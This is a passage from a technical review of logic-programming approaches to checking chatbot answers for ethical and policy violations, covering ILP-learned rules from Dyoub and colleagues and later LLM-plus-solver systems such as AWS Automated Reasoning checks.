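not_supportEvidence(V)
spreadFalseBelief(V)
exploitEmotions(V)
```

Each rule also contains `answer(V)`, which is true in every case. The learner can't produce a rule about rudeness, for example, because there is no template for it. The three conditions can form eight rule bodies. Many combinations of rules give the same verdicts, so there are only 20 distinct hypotheses, including "nothing is unethical" and "everything is unethical".

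Dyoub and colleagues used ILED, a learner that Katzouris and colleagues built to recognise events such as two people walking together in a video. ILED keeps its current rules and revises them when new examples require it, whereas an older learner, XHAIL, has to relearn its rules from all the examples whenever a new one arrives. ILED also stores a compressed summary of the examples its rules cover, so a revision takes at most one pass over the old examples. Katzouris and colleagues found ILED much more efficient than XHAIL, with no loss of accuracy, on data about human activity and city transport.

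### Six conversations

The chatbot paper illustrates the learning with six windows (ILED's term for batches of examples), each holding one question and one answer. The last column below gives the result of checking the printed rules against the facts as stated.

| Window | Facts about the answer | Trainer's verdict | An answer is unethical if | Fits all cases so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no supporting evidence | unethical | it is an answer | yes |
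| 2 | supporting evidence | acceptable | it has no supporting evidence | yes |
| 3 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | (unchanged) | no |
| 4 | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | acceptable | it has no supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief | yes |
| 5 | does neither | acceptable | (unchanged) | yes |
| 6 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | it has no supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief and exploits emotions | yes |

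The answer in window 1 is the claim about a healthy way to lose weight. From this single case ILED produces an absurd rule:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V).
```

By the definition of ILP, nothing is wrong with it. It covers the only unethical answer, there is no acceptable answer to contradict it, and the learner prefers short rules. Window 2 supplies the contradiction, an acceptable answer with evidence behind it, and ILED adds a condition:

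```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
```

In window 3 the chatbot tells a customer that without the product they will become fat. The trainer marks this as unethical because it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief. The only rule at this point requires `not_supportEvidence`, which isn't among the facts for window 3, so the rule misses the case, although the paper says the running hypothesis needs no change. The paper's claim would be correct if window 3 had directly followed window 1, when every answer still counted as unethical.

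The examples only make sense if `not_supportEvidence` has to be given as a fact, and on that reading the entry for window 3 is a mistake. The rule would cover window 3 if a background rule treated every answer as lacking evidence unless a fact showed otherwise, and the employee paper has background rules of this kind for other conditions. But such a rule would also make the answers in windows 4 and 5 count as unsupported, because those windows have no facts about evidence either. Window 5 would then match window 1 in every condition available to the learner but have the opposite verdict, so no hypothesis could fit both.

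The revision in window 4 corrects it by adding a second rule:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), spreadFalseBelief(V).
```

The answer in window 4 exploits emotions but is acceptable, so exploiting emotions can't be what made the answer in window 3 unethical. The only remaining explanation is the false belief. The two rules now fit all four cases. They also fit window 5, so they stay the same.

Window 6 repeats the combination of window 3, which the rule about false beliefs already covers. No revision is needed, yet the paper prints a narrower version of the rule:

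```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), spreadFalseBelief(V), exploitEmotions(V).
```

Of the 20 possible hypotheses, exactly two fit all six windows, the one printed after window 4 and the one printed after window 6. They give different results for an answer that spreads a false belief without playing on emotions, such as a calm statement that only this product can cure the customer's condition. Under the rules printed after window 4, that answer is unethical. Under the final rules, it is unethical only if someone has also recorded that it lacks evidence. Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to spread a false belief that only a certain product can save the customer, so the earlier rules match their intention better. The earlier rules are also shorter, so the learner should have chosen them. A seventh example with a false belief and no emotional appeal would have ruled out one of the two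 hypotheses.

The trainer's verdict in window 4 also conflicts with the paper's description of the task. Dyoub and colleagues want the chatbot to learn that it may appeal to customers' emotions but must not manipulate them by evoking fear or sadness. The fact `exploitEmotions` seems to describe such manipulation, yet the trainer marks it as acceptable on its own in window 4. As a result, neither of the two hypotheses that fit the data forbids manipulation by itself.

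The experiment behind this illustration was preliminary. Dyoub and colleagues ran ILED on a small set of examples stored in a database. They report no accuracy figures for new or old answers, and they leave testing in a real chat to future work. Only two of the six answers in the printed example contain actual text, and the other four are placeholders such as `xxx`.

### Rules for employees

The employee paper gives a more detailed example of XHAIL. A customer asks about a product, and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which has nothing to do with the question. Dyoub and colleagues count this answer as a breach of honesty because it uses an irrelevant but sensitive slogan to attract the customer. The data contain three such answers and two acceptable ones, which are relevant and contain no slogan.

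XHAIL first lists the conclusions it has to explain, here that three particular answers are unethical. For each of them it collects every true condition that the mode declarations allow, which gives the most specific rule for that case. It then replaces the particular answers with variables and deletes as many conditions as it can while still fitting the examples. The printed result, learned in 1.7 seconds, is:

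```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

This rule fits the five examples, but so would a rule with either condition alone, because slogans and irrelevance always occur together in the data. With only the slogan condition, an employee couldn't call a product environmentally friendly even to a customer who had asked about the environment, and with only the irrelevance condition, any off-topic remark would be unethical. XHAIL favors rules with fewer conditions, so it should have deleted one of the two. To single out the printed rule, which is the sensible one, the trainer would have to add a relevant slogan and an irrelevant remark without a slogan, and judge both acceptable.

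With two more kinds of case, XHAIL learned three rules in 9.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the final search. One of the new rules forbids passing on unfavourable information about a competitor. Dyoub and colleagues judge it unprofessional and unethical to answer that a competitor uses substandard materials, even if that is true. Many people would make an exception for a warning that the rival product is dangerous. In ASP, that exception requires one extra condition, `not safety_warning(V1)`, and no other changes to the program.

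The other new rule concerns confidentiality, and as printed it contains an error:

```
unethical(tell(V2, infoabout(V2))) :-
    not authorized(tell(V1, infoabout(V2))), client(V1), client(V2).
```

The body of the rule concerns telling client `V1` about client `V2`, but the head classifies telling `V2` about `V2` as unethical. If any client lacks permission to hear about Alice, the rule makes it unethical to tell Alice about her own account, but not to tell that other client about her. The head should presumably have `V1` in the first position. The error is a small argument for readable rules, since a careful reader can find it in a minute and correct it by changing one character. A comparable fault in a neural network's weights would show up only through testing, if at all.

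Running time was a concern because XHAIL scales poorly and has to relearn everything when new cases arrive. Dyoub and colleagues cite both problems as reasons for moving to ILED. *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics* (Lisi, 2020) also draws on preliminary tests with a couple of ILP algorithms in the same customer-service domain.

### The judgement moves into the facts

The learned rules are precise enough for a solver to apply them in the same way to any number of cases. Under one of them, an answer without supporting evidence is unethical. But the trainer supplied `not_supportEvidence` as a fact, and deciding whether it holds is most of the ethical question. Suppose the manufacturer of a slimming tea has paid for one trial with 30 people, who lost a kilogram on average. Whether this is significant evidence that the tea is a healthy way to lose weight is about as debatable as whether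 the advertisement is honest. It is no easier to decide whether terms such as `exploitEmotions` and `sensitiveSlogan` apply.

Breaking the question up helps somewhat. Two people are more likely to agree on whether evidence exists than on whether an answer is honest, and if they disagree, they know what to look up. The company could also define evidence with a further rule, such as requiring two independent trials for a health claim, so that a clerk could check the facts. The 2019 papers don't add such a rule or measure how often two trainers would record the same facts for the same answer, which would be a simple test of how much vagueness remains.

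Vague facts also make the learning fragile, because ILP by definition requires a hypothesis that fits every example. If a trainer marks one answer as both unsupported and acceptable, perhaps by mistake, the learner has to treat it as a real exception and narrow the rule to exclude it. If no available condition separates that answer from an unethical one, no hypothesis can fit all the examples. Dyoub and colleagues criticise statistical methods for failing to distinguish exceptions from noisy data, but this form of ILP doesn't distinguish them either.

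### When a fact is missing

In practice the program will often lack a fact. The trainer may not have checked the evidence, or the software that reads the conversation may have missed a mention of it. The verdict then depends on how someone wrote the rule. These two rules look almost equivalent:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), unsupported(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not supported(X).
```

They agree whenever the program contains exactly one of the two facts, and they disagree in the other cases:

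| Facts in the program | Rule with `unsupported` | Rule with `not supported` |
|---|---|---|
| `supported` | passes | passes |
| `unsupported` | blocked | blocked |
| neither | passes | blocked |
| both, by mistake | blocked | passes |

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsupported, and the program has no fact about the evidence for 10% of the supported answers and 10% of the unsupported ones. The rule with `unsupported` blocks 45 of the 50 unsupported answers and no supported ones. The rule with `not supported` blocks all 50, along with 95 supported answers. For questions about opening hours, five unsupported answers may do less harm than 95 refusals, but for questions about drug doses, a company would probably accept the refusals.

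Default negation isn't always the cautious choice. In the example of the bus at the railway crossing, `cross :- not train` let the bus drive on when information was missing, because the rule gave a permission. Here the same `not` stands in a rule that condemns, so missing information leads to a refusal. A programmer who wants neither outcome can keep the rule with `unsupported` and send the unknown cases to a person:

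```
check(X) :- answer(X), not supported(X), not unsupported(X).
```

In the example with 1,000 answers, this would refer 100 of them, 5 of which lack support.

### A monitor for dialogues

Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021) built a prototype, described in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, that checks typed answers against ethical rules. It divides the work among six software agents. Two handle the customer's and the chatbot's sides of the conversation. A third extracts the text of the answer, a fourth translates it into ASP facts, and a fifth applies the rules with the solver clingo. The last notifies the chatbot, or the human employee in its place, of a violation.

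Their test case is again the environmentally friendly product. The translator turns the answer into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, and the evaluator uses the rule from the employee paper, now with default negation:

```
unethical(V1) :- sensitiveSlogan(V1), not relevant(V1), answer(V1).
```

The program contains no information about whether the slogan is relevant to the customer's question, so the evaluator treats it as irrelevant and judges the answer unethical. Adding `relevant(environmentally_friendly(productX))` removes that verdict. This is default reasoning, as Dyoub and colleagues say, but it also means that the prototype judged the answer unethical without examining whether the slogan was relevant.

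A missing fact about the slogan has the opposite effect. The program contains a fact, entered in advance, that "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan. If the chatbot had said "good for the planet" and nobody had entered that phrase, the condition `sensitiveSlogan(V1)` would fail and the answer would pass. The rule is thus strict about missing information on relevance but lenient about missing information on slogans, and a company would have to decide which it wants for each condition.

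If the solver derives neither `ethical` nor `unethical`, the prototype asks a human expert to label the case, and ILED learns a new rule from it. This is a sound precaution against treating ignorance as approval. But every rule the group has printed concludes that something is unethical, and none concludes that an answer is ethical. Under these rules alone, every acceptable answer would end without a verdict and go to the expert. The obvious remedy is a further default:

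```
ethical(X) :- answer(X), not unethical(X).
```

With this default the prototype would approve any answer that no rule covers, including those that the expert was there to judge.

The longer account by Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, shows how much work people still have to do. The translator is a simple parser with a small grammar and a small part of the customer-service vocabulary. To teach the system a rule, an expert has to supply background knowledge, mode declarations and examples in the right format. In choosing the mode declarations, the expert decides in advance which considerations could matter. Dyoub and colleagues hope to automate this step.

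In the scenario Dyoub and colleagues describe, the monitor also judges an answer only after the customer has received it, and the chatbot is notified afterwards. They point out that the same component could act as a governor that evaluates each answer first and blocks it if necessary. False alarms would then do much more harm, because they would leave the customer waiting for a reply.

Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on a small set of similar examples and describe their evidence for the approach as informal. They set up a website to collect scenarios from volunteers because privacy concerns make real conversations hard to obtain. None of the papers from 2019 to 2021 reports how often the system's verdicts match a person's on answers it hasn't seen. Dyoub and colleagues argue that evaluation is hard for the whole field because nobody has agreed on a measure of moral performance.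 They are right about morality in general, but they could have used a narrower measure. For example, they could have asked three employees to judge 200 answers each, then compared the system's agreement with the employees to the employees' agreement with one another.

In *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents*, Costantini (2024) returned to the ethics of logic-based agents in general and cited Dyoub's work on evaluating employees in customer-service chats.

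### Duties with numbers

Other researchers had combined ethics with logic programming before. In 2007, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia modeled lying in ASP, with a general rule against lying and exceptions for cases where telling the truth would violate another duty. Fiona Berreby and colleagues later encoded several ethical theories in ASP. Their program evaluates an action under each theory separately, and Dyoub and colleagues criticize it for producing no final decision when the results differ.

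Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and colleagues built a series of systems that address such conflicts. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the first, JEREMY, which picks the action with the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. Criticism of the theory behind JEREMY led to a successor, W.D., based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can outweigh the others in a given case.

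MedEthEx applied this view to medical cases in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. For each training case, people rate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 to 2, and state which action is right. For example, accepting the refusal might score 2 for the patient's autonomy and −1 for the patient's benefit, while trying again to persuade the patient might score −1 and 1. ILP learns from these cases when one action takes precedence over another. EthEl used the same method for a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, and GenEth extended it to dilemmas in several other fields.

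In the employee paper, Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade ethical duties from −2 to 2, and they prefer to learn from the facts of the case. Their objection is partly convincing, because it is unclear how to choose between a 1 and a 2. But a fact such as `exploitEmotions` is also a grade, with only two possible values, and someone has to decide how much emotional pressure makes it true.

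Numbers also make it possible to compare bad options, which the customer-service rules can't do. Suppose an honest answer to a customer would reveal another customer's details, and an evasive one would be misleading. Separate rules could classify both answers as unethical without showing which is worse, while MedEthEx would compare the duties at stake. A programmer could get a similar effect in ASP with weak constraints, but someone would again have to choose the numbers.

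### Why readable rules might be worth the trouble

The 2020 survey makes the general case for logic programming in machine ethics, and parts of it are convincing. A company that has to defend a decision can show the rule and the facts that produced it. Without such rules, the explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and Dyoub and colleagues point out that these approximations are not always faithful. The learned rules need no approximation, because the program that produced the verdict is also the explanation.

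Readable rules also let people who can't program help approve them. Dyoub and colleagues want competent judges or ethicists to determine the rules, or at least to approve those that a machine has learned. An ethicist who read the final rules from the six windows could notice within minutes that none of them bans emotional manipulation alone. The survey cites an experiment in which participants couldn't work out a relation from the data but correctly applied an ILP system's definition of it. Nobody has run such a test with the customer-service rules, but they are so short that people would probably understand them.

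The argument from exceptions is sound in principle, but the experiments make little use of it. None of the rules learned in the six windows contains default negation, and any language with simple if-then rules could express them. The three available conditions all count against an answer, so the learner had no condition that could excuse one. The 2021 monitor comes closer to using exceptions, since in it relevance excuses a slogan.

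Learning from few examples is an advantage where data are scarce, but the background knowledge and mode declarations account for much of that advantage. Six windows were nearly enough to determine the rules because the designers had already reduced ethics to three conditions and 20 hypotheses. With four conditions there would be 168 hypotheses, and with six about 7.8 million. The survey contrasts this approach with statistical methods that need huge training sets. That contrast has weakened since 2020, because a language model can now judge an answer from a written instruction without any examples made for the task. However, its verdict doesn't come with a rule that anyone can inspect.

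A rule learned by ILP is a pattern in judged examples, as a correlation is. The survey therefore goes too far when it contrasts ILP with methods that only find correlations, on the ground that the premises of a logical rule cause its conclusion. In the employee data, every slogan was irrelevant, so no learner could have told from those five cases which of the two features made the answers wrong.

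## Checking text from language models with answer set programs

The simple parser in the 2021 dialogue monitor could have handled few real answers. Large language models, the kind of network behind current chatbots, can read almost any sentence, so several groups have paired them with ASP solvers. The language model reads the text, and the solver applies the rules.

NeurASP can't check a chatbot's answers by treating the chatbot's own network as a classifier. A neural atom needs a fixed list of values that the rules can mention, and the only such list a language model has is its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, or about $10^{470}$, compared with $10^{81}$ possibilities for a Sudoku board. NeurASP also treats outputs as independent, but the probabilities for each token depend on the tokens before it.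 Even if a solver could handle all this, the rules would have to be about tokens. A company's rules are about things like refunds and false claims, and thousands of different sentences can promise the same refund.

The usual design adds a translation step, in which a language model turns the text into facts that use a predefined vocabulary. The solver receives only these facts.

### From an answer to a verdict

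Suppose a customer tells an online shop, "I tried the earbuds and I don't like the sound. Can I send them back?" The chatbot replies that it will refund the full price. The shop's policy rules out refunds on opened hygiene items unless they are faulty. A language model reads the exchange and extracts three facts, with `a1` standing for the chatbot's answer:

```
promises_refund(a1,earbuds).
hygiene_item(earbuds).
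opened(earbuds).
```

The program contains the policy as a rule:

```
violation(A) :- promises_refund(A,P), hygiene_item(P),
                opened(P), not faulty(P).
```

The solver derives `violation(a1)`, and the shop's software holds the answer back. The rule and the facts that triggered it explain the violation: the answer promises a refund on earbuds, earbuds are a hygiene item, the customer has opened them, and the program has no record of a fault.

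Four kinds of error can enter along the way:

| Error | Where it enters | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fact | reading the text | the model doesn't infer from "tried" that the packet is open | forbidden promise goes out |
| Wrong fact | reading the text | the model takes "I don't like the sound" for a fault | forbidden promise goes out |
| Wrong rule | translating the policy | the translator leaves out `not faulty(P)` | solver blocks a permitted refund |
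| No rule | the policy itself | the chatbot advises the customer to claim that the earbuds arrived broken | bad advice goes out |

An answer can pass because the policy permits it, because the model missed a fact or because no rule covers the case, and the check gives the same result each time. The shop can avoid some of the reading errors by taking facts from other sources, such as its product database, which already records which items are hygiene items.

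### Three conditions at 95%

Suppose the language model extracts each of the three facts correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The rule fires only if all three facts are present. Leaving aside the exception for faults, it catches this share of the answers it should catch:

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

Of 1,000 forbidden promises, about 143 would reach customers. A rule with ten conditions would catch only 60% of them. For a rule with three conditions to catch 95%, the model would need to extract each fact correctly 98.3% of the time.

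The errors may well not be independent, because one model reads all three facts from the same text, and a confusing message can lead it to get all three wrong. Such shared errors raise the percentage that a single rule catches. The rule would catch 95% if the errors always fell on the same answers and 85% if they never coincided, so independence is already close to the worst case.

Errors that repeat from one answer to the next are a bigger problem. A model that doesn't connect "tried" with "opened" may miss the fact for every customer who writes "tried". The average can then be 95% even though the rule almost never works for that word, and asking the same model again may not help.

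### Facts from GPT-3, rules by hand

Three years after NeurASP first appeared, the same researchers replaced the image classifier with a language model, GPT-3, in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023). They gave GPT-3 a few example sentences with the matching facts, and wrote the rules themselves. GPT-3 could turn both "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock" into `top_right("C","D")`, but it handled clock positions only after the prompt listed the direction for each hour.

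On bAbI, a collection of 20 simple question-answering tasks, the combination of GPT-3 and an answer set program got 99.99% of the answers right. GPT-3 alone got 86.18% when prompted to reason step by step. The largest gain, from 28.7% to 100%, was in path finding, where the answer depends on combining several facts correctly.

The bAbI sentences come from simple templates. CLUTRR, a set of stories about families, uses templates written by crowd workers, and GPT-3 made more mistakes on it. The system answered 363 of 400 stories correctly. Another 16 answers counted as wrong because of mistakes in the dataset. The remaining 21, about 5% of the total, were wrong because GPT-3 misread the text, even though the vocabulary covered only family relations. For example, it extracted a fact that made Watt or Celestine the other's mother from a sentence in which the two ask their mother a question.

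### Rules from language models

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* (2023), the three researchers then had language models write the rules as well. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong rule usually runs without an error message.

Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-ARC*, tried to find such rules by testing them. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an ASP program and tests for it. Each test adds some facts and lists conclusions that must or must not follow. The solver clingo ran the tests and returned any failures with an explanation, and the model revised its program. The best version, which they also trained on records of such revisions, scored 88.32% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, compared with the previous best of 78.9%. Writing tests added 6.6 percentage points, and revising the program after failed tests added another 5.

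The model that writes the rules also writes the tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass every test without capturing the intended meaning. One of the translations they gave GPT-4 Turbo as a model to follow has this problem. It turns "Some baby elephants are sleepy" into a choice rule:

```
{sleepy(X)} :- baby_elephant(X).
```

The rule allows any baby elephant to be sleepy, but it also allows answer sets in which none is, so it is weaker than the sentence. A test of whether a baby elephant can be sleepy would pass. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, cites recent work on the related problem of incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Comparing verdicts can't reveal such a translation until it gives a different result on a new case.

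Newer models write much better programs. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) had nine models write the rules for answering questions about pictures and videos, with a solver available to run them. Three of the four strongest models reached 100% on CLEVR, which uses computer-drawn shapes, and scores on GQA, which uses photographs, ranged from 92.8% to 98.8%. Supplying handwritten rules from other datasets changed the accuracy of three of the four by at most 3.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 3 to 19 points. These datasets come with thousands of questions and known answers, but someone would have to write an answer key for a company's refund policy.

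### Airline fees, taxes and workplace messages

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, applied ASP to the kind of written policies businesses use. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into an ASP program and a form listing the facts the program needs. For each query, a smaller model filled in the form without seeing the policy, and clingo derived the decision.

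The tasks were to compute airline baggage costs, compute income tax, find violations of the American basketball league's salary rules, and classify workplace messages as safe or unsafe. The table compares the largest and smallest of four models, each first with the policy in its prompt and then with the solver:

| Task | GPT-OSS 120B, prompt | GPT-OSS 120B, solver | Granite 8B, prompt | Granite 8B, solver |
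|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline costs | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball salaries | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace messages | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver also made the decisions more stable. Nair and colleagues reworded every query in six ways, for instance by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. On the reworded airline queries, GPT-OSS was right 98% of the time with the solver and 27% without it.

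The prompted models may have been at a disadvantage, because their airline answers averaged 63 tokens, which leaves little room for written calculations. Claude Opus 4.7, probably the strongest model involved, wrote the programs but didn't answer the queries itself. The results therefore show that a small model with a good program beats the same small model alone, but not how much a stronger model would gain if it had room to calculate.

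The tax results suggest errors in the rules. All four models scored 31% overall and had the same scores at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to misread the same number of queries, so most of the errors probably come from the program they shared. Nair and colleagues say that some of their translated policies have known gaps, but they don't connect this to the tax scores.

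Granite repeated one misreading in the airline problems. It entered "U.S." as the route for a passenger flying from Wuhan to Portland, so the solver applied domestic fees. It did the same for passengers from Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. Checking only domestic passengers would not have revealed the error.

The airline program also exposed an ambiguity in the policy, which doesn't specify which bag travels free when the bags have different weights. As a result, the program had two or three answer sets for 94 of the 300 queries. Nair and colleagues added an optimisation rule that picks the cheapest option. A language model that answers directly might choose one reading without anyone noticing the ambiguity.

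The workplace messages are the closest of the four tasks to checking a chatbot's text, and there the solver didn't help. A rule such as not working under the influence of drugs has only one condition, so the entire task is deciding whether a message meets it. As with the vague terms in the ethics rules, that judgement is made when the facts are produced, before the solver applies the rule. Granite classified a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks company policy as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords.

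### Letting the solver decide what to say

A solver can also act before the chatbot writes anything. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes a restaurant guide called AutoConcierge that works this way. GPT-4 turns the customer's request into facts. The ASP program checks whether the facts include the type of food, price range and rating, then either requests any missing details or picks a restaurant. A language model then puts the result into words.

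The reasoning uses s(CASP), a variant of ASP that starts from a question and works backwards to the facts that support an answer. It doesn't ground the program, and it returns only the part of an answer set relevant to the question. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), people can easily follow this reasoning, and software can turn its steps into an explanation in ordinary language.

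Translation can still lose part of the customer's meaning. In Zeng's sample conversation, the customer will eat anything except curry, and GPT-4 records that as a ban on Indian and Thai restaurants. The program will never suggest a Thai noodle bar, but it might suggest a Japanese curry house. In a separate test on 500 restaurant descriptions, GPT-3.5 produced the right facts with 89.33% accuracy. Zeng takes this as evidence that the model is fully capable of the task. If that were the accuracy for each fact, a rule with three conditions would apply in only 71% of the cases where it should. Current models would presumably do better.

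The solver selects the content of a reply but not its wording, and Zeng doesn't describe any check that the final sentence matches the selected content. In a second chatbot, which talks about films and books, GPT-4 also supplies the plots. The paper includes sample conversations but doesn't count how many replies differ from what the solver selected.

### Whether the text stays within a policy

Most of these results support the claim that a solver, given the right facts and rules, draws conclusions more accurately than a language model working alone. The evidence covers question answering, logic problems and airline fees, although some of the comparisons used weak baselines.

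A separate claim is that a solver keeps a language model's text within a policy. To test this, a company could have a chatbot answer 1,000 customers with the solver checking its answers and 1,000 without it. Reviewers who don't know which answers were checked would count the answers that break the policy and the good answers that the solver held back. None of the papers on the ASP systems above reports such a test. The nearest evidence comes from systems that use other kinds of logic.

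*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 company guidelines. A legal team verified the correct verdicts. A language model answered true-or-false questions about each clause, such as whether a deadline is at most ten days, and the solver Z3 applied the rules. This method was right 93.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 with the guidelines in its prompt scored 75.8%, below the 86.5% from calling everything compliant. For 97% of the decisions, the verdict was the same in all ten repeated runs.

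Nearly half of the improvement came from clearer wording. When GPT-4.1 received the rules rewritten for the solver alongside the original guidelines, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% without any solver. People wrote the agreements, but the same method could check a chatbot's answers. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) checks the conversations and actions of AI agents, using small models to evaluate the separate conditions and ordinary code to combine the results. Mazza and Levi claim accuracy comparable to that of the strongest reasoning models, with more stable verdicts and at lower cost.

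Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a tool that checks chatbot answers against a policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model translates the policy into logical formulas, which an expert can review. For each answer, three language models separately translate the text into premises and a conclusion. ARc approves the answer only if all three translations agree in meaning and the conclusion follows from the policy.

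ARc was tested on 563 answers, three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed. Most of the wrong answers were made by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition, so they may not resemble a chatbot's real mistakes.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
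| ARc, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |

ARc approved far fewer wrong answers than the language model did, but also far fewer correct ones. Its approvals were only slightly more likely to be right than the language model's. An and colleagues defend this trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do harm, while a refused answer can be revised or sent to a person.

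Their headline figure, 99.4% soundness, is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report the share of correct answers approved. AWS is less careful in its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), where it promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In this test, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses.

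The three translations also give a rough test of whether their errors are independent. With one translation, ARc approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. If three translations failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on about one in 9,000 wrong answers. With three translations, ARc approved 10 out of 558, or about one in 56. Either the models often make the same mistake, or the errors come from the policy formulas that all three share.

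A mistake in those formulas can make the checker judge a correct answer impossible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns about an unconditional statement that the user is eligible for parental leave, because the checker then treats any answer that the user isn't eligible as a contradiction. In a case study, An and colleagues had ARc translate an airline's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc translated both as strict rules, so it judged a correct answer about denied boarding to be impossible.

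ASP suits this pattern, because the general rule can be a default:

```
refund(P)    :- denied_boarding(P).
no_refund(P) :- flight_operated(P), did_not_travel(P), not refund(P).
```

The translator still has to recognise that the first sentence of the policy has exceptions. If it overlooks the later section, the ASP program will reject the refund with no sign of an error.

In the case study, experts spent several hours correcting the formulas. ARc then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 wrong ones, down from 2. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the review included about two thirds of the test cases.

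A misleading answer can pass a logical check even if its translation into logic is perfect. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a statement than logically follows from it. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that a slimming tea has no known side effects. If nobody has ever tested the tea, the statement is true, but many customers will conclude that the tea is safe. Chan and colleagues suggest using a language model to look for such inferences, since language models tend to reason as people do.

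Rules work better when the system's output already has a fixed form. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes an airline agent that changes bookings through six software commands. A command to cancel a booking identifies the booking, so the checker doesn't have to interpret a sentence. A language model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules that block forbidden commands. The rules gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 handwritten tests, missing only a ban on paying for flight changes with a travel certificate. They also allowed all 49 booking changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. The rules limit the agent's changes to bookings, but the agent could still falsely tell a customer that a refund is on its way.
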